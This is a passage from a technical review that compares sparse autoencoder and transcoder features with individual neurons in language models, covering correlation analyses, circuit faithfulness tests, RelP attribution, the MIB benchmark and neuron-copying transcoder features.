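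These SAEs work on the residual stream halfway through the model, so a feature could just reflect the activity of one neuron in an earlier layer. Researchers could then have found it by inspecting neurons, without an SAE. To check this, Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of features from the smallest SAE and correlated each with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or less. Taking the highest value across many neurons can only raise the correlation, which makes the low result more convincing.

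Anthropic's researchers also looked at what the best-matching neurons respond to and found almost no resemblance to the features. Separately, they compared 50 random neurons with 50 random features. The neurons appeared significantly less interpretable and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. The features also scored higher for interpretability when 100 features and 100 neurons were scored automatically, this time by Claude 3 Opus.

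The last comparison measured specificity. Claude 3 Opus read texts that activated a unit and rated how well the unit's description fit them, from 0 (the description is irrelevant throughout) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text). Features were significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer. Specificity usually fell as activations became weaker, as when a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

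### What a correlation of 0.3 can mean

The natural reading of a low correlation is that the feature combines many neurons. Suppose a feature adds up $m$ neurons with equal weights, and the neurons vary independently with the same standard deviation $s$. In a direction of length one, each weight is $1/\sqrt{m}$, so

$$f = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_m}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The standard deviation of $f$ is again $s$, and its covariance with any one of the neurons is $s^2/\sqrt{m}$. The correlation is therefore

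$$\frac{s^2/\sqrt{m}}{s \cdot s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If neurons were independent and a feature were an equally weighted sum of them, a feature whose highest correlation with any neuron was 0.3 would be spread over about 11 neurons. The base64 feature, at 0.18, would be spread over about 31, and the Hebrew feature, at 0.1, over 100. Unequal weights would not reduce these numbers, because the squared correlations would still add up to 1, and if none exceeded 0.09, there would have to be at least 12 neurons. These estimates are only rough guides, because real neurons are not independent and a feature's activation passes through a nonlinearity.

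A feature that depends on one neuron alone can also have a modest correlation with it. An SAE's encoder can subtract a threshold from a neuron's activation, which leaves a feature that is active only when the neuron is strongly active. Take a neuron that is active on 3% of tokens, and a feature that has an activation of 1 on the strongest part of that activity and 0 elsewhere:

| Feature is active on | Correlation if the neuron's active values are nearly equal | Correlation if they are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum |
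|---|---|---|
| The strongest third of the neuron's activations | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| The strongest 9% | 0.30 | 0.49 |

When the values are nearly equal, the correlation is roughly the square root of the share of the neuron's activity that the feature covers. A feature that covers a third of the activity has a correlation of about 0.58, and one that covers 9% has a correlation of about 0.3, the same as a feature spread over 11 neurons. The correlation alone therefore cannot distinguish a feature that combines many neurons from one that covers a small part of a single neuron's activity.

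If a feature for Arabic only picked out the highest activations of one neuron, that neuron's strongest examples would all be in Arabic. Bricken and colleagues found only one Arabic context and no Hebrew among the strongest examples of any neuron, which rules out this explanation for the Arabic and Hebrew features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, features did not resemble their best-matching neurons, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation because the inspection was informal. The remaining 18% of features have a correlation above 0.3 with some neuron, and later work on transcoders found features that nearly copy a single neuron.

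### How widely features are spread over neurons

Decoder weights show more directly how a feature is spread across neurons. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on another one-layer model, which had 2,048 neurons. He squared each feature's decoder weights and calculated the shares of the total that came from the largest weight and from the next nine.

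About 3.9% of the features had over 35% of their total weight on one neuron and less than 10% on the next nine. Another 4.0% depended mainly on two to ten neurons. For the remaining 92.1%, which Nanda calls dense, the ten largest weights made up less than 35% of the total. A dense feature with equal weights would involve at least 29 neurons, and its correlation with each would be at most 0.19 under the assumptions above.

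Nanda found this surprising because he had expected features to use few neurons. But the neuron axes still matter. For almost all features, the weights include more unusually large values than a random direction would have.

His results have several limitations. He excluded the features that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, which were about 60% of the total. A bug kept him from constraining the decoder vectors to length one, which may have affected other results. He also could not rule out that the SAE adds noise to features whose true directions involve fewer neurons.

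Part of a feature's spread over neurons may make no difference to what the network does. In the model Nanda studied, 2,048 neurons write to a residual stream with only 512 coordinates, so three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Nanda found that a substantial part of each feature's weights lies in those dimensions. Anthropic's small model has the same ratio, with 512 neurons and 128 coordinates.

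Features spread over many neurons also seem at odds with how an MLP layer works. If a feature of strength 1 is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each neuron's input changes by only 0.1. A smooth nonlinearity is almost a straight line over a small enough change, so it is hard to see how the layer could compute anything new with the feature.

The post *Some additional SAE thoughts* resolves the difficulty with a short calculation. For an input of strength $x$ along a direction with equal weights on $n$ neurons, the output along the same direction is

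$$n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{n}}\right) = \sqrt{n}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

With 100 neurons, an input of 10 moves each neuron by 1, enough to bring out its full nonlinearity. The input has to be ten times as strong as it would for a single neuron, not a hundred times. Stronger inputs interfere more with one another, so the layer can handle fewer such features at once.

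The signs of the weights matter as well. If half of them are negative, the output depends on $\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t)$, where $t = x/\sqrt{n}$. For ReLU and its smooth variant GELU, this difference is exactly $t$, so the nonlinearity cancels out. A spread-out feature can therefore take part in the layer's computation, but only if most of its weights have the same sign.

### When a few coordinates dominate the activity

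In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can distort both the features an SAE learns and the usual measures of its quality. In the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

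Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much the model's loss rises when a feature's activation is set to zero. They then trained another SAE from a different random start and checked whether each feature had a match in it, meaning a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. One would expect the opposite, because the features that matter most to a model should be the easiest to find again.

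This happens because an SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways. A single feature along it with an activation of 10 gives a vector of length 10. Two features at 60 degrees on either side, each with an activation of 10, give the same vector because their sideways parts cancel. A top-$k$ SAE limits only the number of active features, so training doesn't strongly favor the single feature, and each run can produce a different set. When features cancel in this way, setting one of them to zero disturbs the cancellation, so the loss rises sharply and the feature looks important.

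A penalty on the size of activations discourages this, since the penalty is 20 for the pair and 10 for the single feature. Both Anthropic studies used SAEs with ReLU and such a penalty. SAEs of this type shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features between runs, so the instability is unlikely to explain Anthropic's results. For top-$k$ SAEs, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the shared proportion from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

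An SAE can also have a good reconstruction score despite large errors. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B reconstructed 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The variance outside that direction is only about 0.1% of the total, so missing a third of it lowers the score by less than 0.04 percentage points.

Correlations between features and neurons have a similar weakness, because large deviations count far more than small ones. Suppose a feature and a neuron both have an activation of 1 on the same ten tokens of a 1,000-token text and 0 on the rest, except that the neuron has an activation of 20 on the first token, where the feature's activation is 0. Their correlation is only 0.15, but it would be 1 without the first token. Before treating a low correlation as evidence that two units differ, one should check whether a few extreme tokens produce it.

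### What explanation scores leave untested

Automated explanation scores have become the standard way to compare features with neurons, and newer scoring methods that take less compute are now used alongside Anthropic's. In *detection*, a language model predicts whether a whole text activates the feature or neuron. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether a highlighted token does.

A low score in any version may mean that the unit has no clear meaning, that the description is poor, or that the model making the predictions is too weak. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid descriptions. They show a person or a language model four texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and ask which is the odd one out. When they tried this themselves on 56 features from a small model, they picked the right text 65% of the time, compared with 20% for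 guessing. For texts from the strongest tenth of activations, they were right 78% of the time. People can therefore recognise what many features respond to without putting it into words.

Paulo and Belrose point out that the score is purely correlational, so it does not measure the unit's effect on the output. The odd-one-out test does not measure this either.

Explanation scores are also a poor measure of *sensitivity*, the chance that a feature is active when its concept is present. The test texts mostly come from places where the unit is active or from random text, where a specific concept rarely occurs. A feature that is inactive on half of all harmful requests can therefore score highly if it is active only on harmful requests. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity for abstract features, partly because unbiased examples of a concept are hard to collect. As a basic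 check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to measure feature sensitivity on a large scale. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, without describing the feature, and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

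With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may be due to chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, but almost never 0.2 or less. The generated texts were suitable. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

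Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, would produce such a decline. The averages cover only features that were active often enough and remained active on shortened texts, which excluded 79% of features in the largest SAEs. Tian and colleagues did not test neurons, so the experiment does not show whether features are more or less sensitive than neurons.

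## Neurons and dictionary features on the same causal tests

Anthropic's comparisons mostly concerned what activates a unit. Researchers can also compare neurons with dictionary features by counting how many of each are needed to account for a model's behaviour. They choose a behaviour, rank the units by their effect on it, and check how well the model performs when only the top units work normally. If a behaviour takes a hundred features but thousands of neurons, the features describe that computation more compactly.

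### Faithfulness and completeness

The standard test behaviour is subject-verb agreement, in four types of sentence:

| Type | Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

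Each sentence has a counterfactual version in which the subject of the missing verb changes number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The measure $m$ is the logit difference between the correct and the wrong verb.

A circuit here is a set of nodes, and a node is one neuron or feature at one token position. To test a circuit, researchers mean-ablate every node outside it, which means setting each one to its average activation over the dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, and half of the subjects are plural. Mean ablation sets it to 0.5 on every sentence, so it no longer carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

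Write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit, $M \setminus C$ for everything outside it, and $\varnothing$ for the model with all nodes ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit works normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example:

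| Run | Logit difference | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 1 |
| All nodes ablated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everything outside the circuit ablated | 3.3 | 0.8 (faithfulness) |
| Only the circuit ablated | 1.2 | 0.2 (completeness) |

Faithfulness and completeness don't have to add up to 1. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 after plural subjects and an average of 0.5, and the logit difference equals the larger of the two activations. A circuit with only the first neuron has a faithfulness of 1, because the larger activation is still 1. Its completeness is also 1, because the second neuron still has an activation of 1 when the first is ablated, which faithfulness alone would not show.

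### What the first comparison counted as a neuron

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran this test on Pythia-70M, and the version published in 2025 added Gemma 2 2B. They used SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients and kept the features whose estimate exceeded a threshold, so a lower threshold gave a larger circuit. They then repeated the procedure, replacing features with what they called neurons.

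The features did far better. In Pythia, 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma, the corresponding numbers were 500 nodes and about 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit destroyed the behaviour, while doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

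However, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any coordinate of the model's internal vectors. For an MLP layer, they therefore tested the coordinates of its output, not its neurons.

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates in each MLP output. Suppose one neuron controls the verb, its write weights are equally large on all of these coordinates, and later layers read along the same direction. Each coordinate then carries 1/2,304 of the effect. A circuit would need 1,152 output coordinates to account for half of the behaviour, even though the single neuron accounts for all of it.

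Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs of each type to find the circuits and 40 others to evaluate them. Using the same method to estimate effects, they found that circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity gives the neurons a privileged basis. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the high-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

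They found a reduction of the same size in Gemma 2 2B, the model for which Marks and colleagues had counted 50,000 "neurons". In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons came close to SAE features. Using a wider SAE for the 2B model, with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, did not significantly change circuit size.

In Llama, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did at this stage. The remaining gap depended on how the researchers estimated each unit's effect.

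### How RelP differs from integrated gradients

Patching every neuron separately would take one run of the model per neuron, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching, the estimate that needs the least compute, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient at the original activation. Guo and colleagues used the same calculation, so attribution patching has the same weakness for large changes.

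*Integrated gradients* (IG) samples the gradient at several points:

1. Find the change $\Delta v$ in the node's activation between the counterfactual sentence and the original.
2. Set the node to evenly spaced values between the two activations, and compute the gradient of $m$ at each value.
3. Multiply the average gradient by $\Delta v$.

Arora and colleagues used ten values, so IG took ten backward passes. Their alternative, relevance patching (RelP), needs one. They developed it at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, whose name for it they adopted. It changes the model's gradients instead of sampling them:

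1. Run the model normally on the original sentence and save all the activations.
2. Write each nonlinear operation as a product, and treat one factor as a constant with the value it had in this run. Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, is $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ here is the logistic function, and RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ constant. It does the same with the number by which each normalisation step divides, and with the attention weights, which set how much each token takes from the others.
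3. Compute the gradient of $m$ for every node, in one backward pass through this simplified model.
4. Multiply each node's gradient by $\Delta v$.

SiLU itself shows the difference. When its input falls from 0 to −1.28, its output falls from 0 to −0.28. Attribution patching estimates no effect because the gradient at −1.28 is zero. IG averages the gradients between the two inputs, which gives 0.22, and multiplying this by the input change of −1.28 gives −0.28. RelP treats $\sigma(-1.28)$ as a constant 0.22 and gives the same result from a single gradient.

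The match is exact here because the change starts from 0. If the input falls from 2 to −1.28, the output falls by 2.04, but RelP still uses a slope of 0.22 and estimates a fall of only 0.71. RelP is therefore an approximation too, and how well it works in a deep network has to be tested.

Gated MLPs need one more rule, because a gradient method gives each of the two multiplied terms credit for the whole product. With terms 2 and 3, the product is 6, but the credits are 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. RelP's *half rule* halves the gradient at each such product, so the credits add up to 6. Without it, the attribution along a path would double at every MLP layer the path goes through.

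Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But when they used RelP and IG to find circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, and RelP needed less computation.

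Arora and colleagues found that RelP clearly improved on IG for neurons in Llama. A circuit of about 200 neurons chosen with RelP reached almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task, which closed the gap with SAE features. RelP helped the SAEs for MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those for the residual stream. RelP uses the simplified model only to rank nodes, and the scores come from ablations in the original model, so errors in RelP's estimates cannot inflate them.

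Each of the 200 nodes is a neuron at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice. One neuron in layer 19, for example, is among the highest-scoring nodes at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. Attention runs normally throughout and isn't counted, so the 200 nodes account only for the MLP layers' contribution.

### Circuits without sentence pairs

Sentences in ordinary text don't come paired with counterfactual versions, so Arora and colleagues also searched for circuits using only the original sentences. They replaced the activation on the counterfactual sentence with zero, so a neuron's RelP score became its activation times its gradient. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other representations, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG. The results were similar when they ablated nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their averages.

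The researchers still had to name the wrong verb to calculate the logit difference, so this setting removes only part of the preparation. A behaviour with no obvious wrong answer needs a different measure, which they used in their next case.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps in one language model using cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps among the neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 such questions.

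They used the sum of the five highest logits as the measure and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons, after they had excluded 12 by hand. Each neuron already had automatic descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative, because a neuron in a gated MLP can have either sign. From the 257 neurons, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found:

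| Group | Neurons | Example, with what it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | layer 19, neuron 2520, negative: Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | layer 19, neuron 4478, positive: statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | layer 0, neuron 12136, negative: mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | layer 6, neuron 10965, negative, and layer 21, neuron 3093, positive |
| Say a capital | 4 | layer 23, neuron 8079, negative: "is" in text about state capitals |
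| Say Austin | 3 | layer 30, neuron 8371, positive: words that end in "un" |

Some of the labels are only approximate. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a neuron for words ending in "un" belongs to the Austin group only because of what it does on this question. The researchers also knew which groups they were looking for, and the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit.

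As an independent check, Arora and colleagues steered the model by multiplying the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Steering changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "state", and each change fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

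They then steered a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions, with factors from 0 to 2. This could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. The sparse circuit is therefore not just a product of the agreement sentences, and one of its neurons has the same role across many questions. Steering the "state" group failed, so part of the proposed chain lacks support from steering.

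### A benchmark with named variables

Small circuits show where a behaviour happens, but researchers may also want to find a particular quantity inside the model. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested SAE features on this task. In two-digit addition, for example, the quantity is the carry. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry, because 7 + 5 exceeds 9, while 30 + 47 has none. Copying only the carry value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such interventions that produce the predicted answer.

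The benchmark also covers two quantities in multiple-choice science questions: the position of the correct choice and the letter printed next to it. Mueller and colleagues changed the positions and letters separately, so that copying one quantity should lead to a different answer than copying the other.

All methods worked on the residual stream. For raw coordinates and SAE features, the researchers trained a mask that selects which of them to copy. DAS instead learned new directions from the interventions. The scores below are averages over layers:

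| Model and quantity | DAS | Raw coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, position of the answer | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, answer letter | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, position of the answer | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer letter | 88 | 85 | 74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, carried one | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, carried one | 54 | 47 | 38 |

On the science questions, SAE features scored 9 to 14 points lower than raw coordinates. The gap was still 6 to 15 points when each method used its best layer. For the carried 1 in Gemma, all three methods did equally poorly, perhaps because Gemma doesn't represent the carry separately.

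Mueller and colleagues summarise the result as SAE features being no better than "neurons", but they too use the word for any coordinate of a hidden vector. Residual-stream coordinates have little special meaning, so their lead over SAE features is no evidence for neurons in the sense used here. That lead does count against the SAEs, because a dictionary that isolated the position of the answer should have done better than nearly arbitrary axes. The score measures accuracy but not sparsity, since it doesn't depend on how many coordinates or features the mask keeps.

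Another part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and averages the distance from 1, so 0 is the best score. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on it with Llama 3.1 8B. RelP's average score of 0.08 equals that of plain attribution patching, although they describe RelP as the best method. The better of the two IG variants for connections scored 0.10, and random circuits scored 0.74. RelP's large advantage on individual neurons therefore does not extend to larger components.

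The benchmark also shows that a better estimate of each component's effect does not always produce a better circuit. On the "Mary and John" task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, patching every connection individually got a worse score (0.49) than attribution patching (0.15), which only approximates those effects. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for the exact method, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that it tests each connection alone. In the earlier example with two interchangeable neurons, patching either one has no effect, so this method would leave both out of the circuit.

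The size of a circuit, whether of neurons or features, is therefore an upper limit on how many units the behaviour needs, and a better search could find a smaller circuit. Ranking neurons against features by circuit size is valid only for a given search method, as the change from IG to RelP showed.

### Templates, error terms and readability

The 200 neurons account for the choice between "is" and "are" in short agreement sentences that follow a few templates. A full account of each sentence would probably need many more neurons. Mean ablation doesn't change a neuron that is equally active on every sentence, so the circuit could leave out all the neurons that prepare the model to produce a verb of any kind without becoming less faithful. SAE features benefit in the same way, so this limits the absolute numbers more than the comparison. The capital-city questions extend the neuron results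 to another task, but Arora and colleagues compared circuit sizes for neurons and SAE features only on agreement.

Counting nodes also favours the SAEs in one respect, because a feature circuit can include the SAE's whole reconstruction error as one node. In Llama, this error is a vector of 4,096 numbers, while a neuron's activation, which also counts as one node, is a single number. In their Pythia SAEs, Marks and colleagues found that the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. They acknowledged that error nodes cannot be fairly compared with neurons, and also tested circuits without them. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model and limited how faithful any feature circuit could be, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

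Arora and colleagues kept the SAE error nodes in their comparison. Neurons have no such error because they are the layer's actual activations. Neurons matched the SAE circuits despite lacking error nodes, which makes the result stronger. The result would be weaker if better SAEs, with smaller errors, produced much smaller circuits.

A small circuit may still be hard to understand. In Marks and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than "neurons", and features from the circuits as more interpretable than random ones. To test whether people could also use the circuits, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. A person then examined the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 that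 seemed irrelevant to the profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features removed using the true labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 "neurons" removed using the true labels | 75.5% | 73.2% |

These accuracies are for a balanced set of biographies, where a classifier that ignores gender should get about 50% in the last column. Marks and colleagues gave up on having a person select neurons, because almost none were interpretable. But the "neurons" were again coordinates, so the experiment does not show how real neurons would have performed. Removing equal numbers of features and coordinates also puts coordinates at a disadvantage if a concept is spread over many of them.

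The evidence on the readability of individual neurons is mixed. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues found a neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and related to the noun's number, while those at the last word were in late layers and related to the verb's form. But one late neuron activates positively at the ends of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in other languages.

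The connections between neurons are even harder to follow. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they propose grouping neurons automatically and improving the neurons' descriptions. Neurons can match SAE features in circuit size on this task, but it is still unclear whether people can understand the two kinds of circuit equally well.

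## Transcoder features that copy single neurons

Neurons and learned features might give circuits of similar size because many of the features are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of transcoder features with those of individual neurons and found thousands of near copies in a single layer. Researchers had little reason to expect this. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for circuit analysis partly because SAE features typically combine "extremely many neurons", each with its own nonlinearity.

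### One input and one output direction for each sign

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in their study have gated MLPs, so each neuron has two sets of read weights, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. Its activation on an input $x$ is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

A transcoder feature has only one encoder vector, so the neuron's two sets of read weights have to become one direction before anyone can compare them. When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and the activation is roughly a product:

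$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the second square is zero and the activation is about 9. It then depends only on $u + g$, the dot product of $x$ with $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3, the first square is zero and the activation is about −9. It then depends only on $g - u$, the dot product of $x$ with $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$.

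Strong activations mostly have a positive $g$, while $u$ is positive or negative about equally often. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units. One reads along the sum of the neuron's two sets of read weights and writes along its write weights, and the other reads along their difference and writes in the opposite direction. The approximation holds fairly well even when $g$ and $u$ differ in size. For example, if $g$ is 5 and $u$ is 1, and the two sets of read weights are equally long and at right angles, the direction to which the neuron is most sensitive still has a cosine of 0.83 with the sum.

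A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder have cosines above a threshold with the read and write directions, respectively, of the same neuron. The threshold is 0.6 in some tests and 0.7 in others, both far above chance. In Gemma 3 4B, the best match for a random direction among a layer's 20,480 signed neurons would have a cosine of about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a separate cluster, but the gap between them and the other features falls anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the transcoder.

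### How common the copies are

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted neuron features in 13 open-source transcoders. The table gives some of the results at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over each half of the model's layers.

| Model | Share of all features, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
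| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

In seven of the 13 transcoders, neuron features account for over half of the activity in the second half of the model. Their share is larger in the second half than in the first in 11 of the 13, but it is not always small in the first half. The figures are higher at a single layer two thirds of the way through the model with a threshold of 0.6, where neuron features account for between 58% and 83% of activity in the Gemma 3 models.

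Neuron features account for so much of the activity because they are active over ten times as often as other features. At that layer of Gemma 3 4B, one transcoder has 262,000 features, about 23,000 of them neuron features. On an average token, 47 features are active, and about 30 of those are neuron features. The pattern is similar in circuits. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up about 38% of the nodes for one transcoder and at least 40% for every other transcoder tested. In the first third, they made up at most 33%.

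One can also count the neurons that have a copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had a feature with a matching decoder when the transcoder had 32,000 features. The share rose to 93% with 256,000 features and stayed there with a million.

A transcoder may reproduce a neuron's effect without copying the neuron. To study this in a simpler case, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLPs to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP with the same design and the same number of neurons copied only 72.6% of the originals at a threshold of 0.7. One with a quarter as many neurons copied about 9% of the originals, by a looser criterion, and reproduced the output of another 7% without any matching neuron. For example, it had no copy of a neuron that responds to opening brackets, but a neuron for dashes and several others for punctuation together pushed the output in that neuron's direction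 at the right moments. The cosine criterion therefore undercounts the neurons whose effect a learned model reproduces.

### Whether copies in weight behave like their neurons

A feature and a neuron with similar weights may still differ in activity, because their thresholds may differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski used each neuron's activation to predict whether the matching feature is active on a token. The median AUC was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7.

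These pairs were chosen only for having similar decoders, and they deliberately covered a wide range of encoder similarity. The median AUC rose with encoder similarity, from about 0.61 for pairs with an encoder cosine between 0.3 and 0.5 to about 0.98 between 0.7 and 0.85, and 0.998 above that. Features that meet the full criterion therefore follow their neurons closely, but a similar decoder alone does not ensure this.

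As with rare phrases, a neuron can have a high AUC and still mismatch the feature on many tokens. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, an AUC of 0.977 means that, in every thousand tokens, the neuron's activation is higher on about 23 inactive tokens than on the active one, on average. With an AUC of 0.998, it is higher on about two.

The neuron features in Gemma 3 4B were active about a third as often as their neurons, if a neuron counts as active when it is among the 32 strongest in its layer. The match was closest when the features were strongest. When a neuron feature was the most active feature on a token, its neuron typically ranked 12th in its layer, compared with around 250th when the feature ranked 32nd.

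Activity still says little about whether the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the layer. If two coordinates of the input are always equal, a feature can read the wrong one and still reproduce the output on every text. To detect errors of this kind, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared *Jacobians*. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives, for one input, how much each coordinate of the output would change if each coordinate of the input changed slightly. For a transcoder, it is

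$$J = \sum_{\text{active } f} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $f$. *Jacobian alignment* is the cosine between the transcoder's matrix and the layer's, with each matrix written out as one long vector. In the example with two equal coordinates, it is 0.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone each had an alignment of about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. An equal number of the layer's strongest neurons as active features had higher alignment than the whole transcoder, by 0.1 to 0.2 in the late layers of the six Gemma transcoders tested.

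The definition of a neuron feature guarantees part of this result. The cosine between two matrices of the form $d\,e^{\top}$ is the cosine between their $d$ vectors times the cosine between their $e$ vectors, so a feature with a cosine of 0.8 on both sides has an alignment of 0.64 with its neuron's contribution. The low score of the remaining features is more informative, because a feature that combined several neurons in the right proportions would also have raised the alignment.

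Even so, a low score doesn't mean those features are useless. The measure counts all input directions equally, including those in which real activations hardly vary, where training hardly penalizes a transcoder's errors. The Jacobian also describes only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare the effects of larger interventions.

### Which features return with another random start

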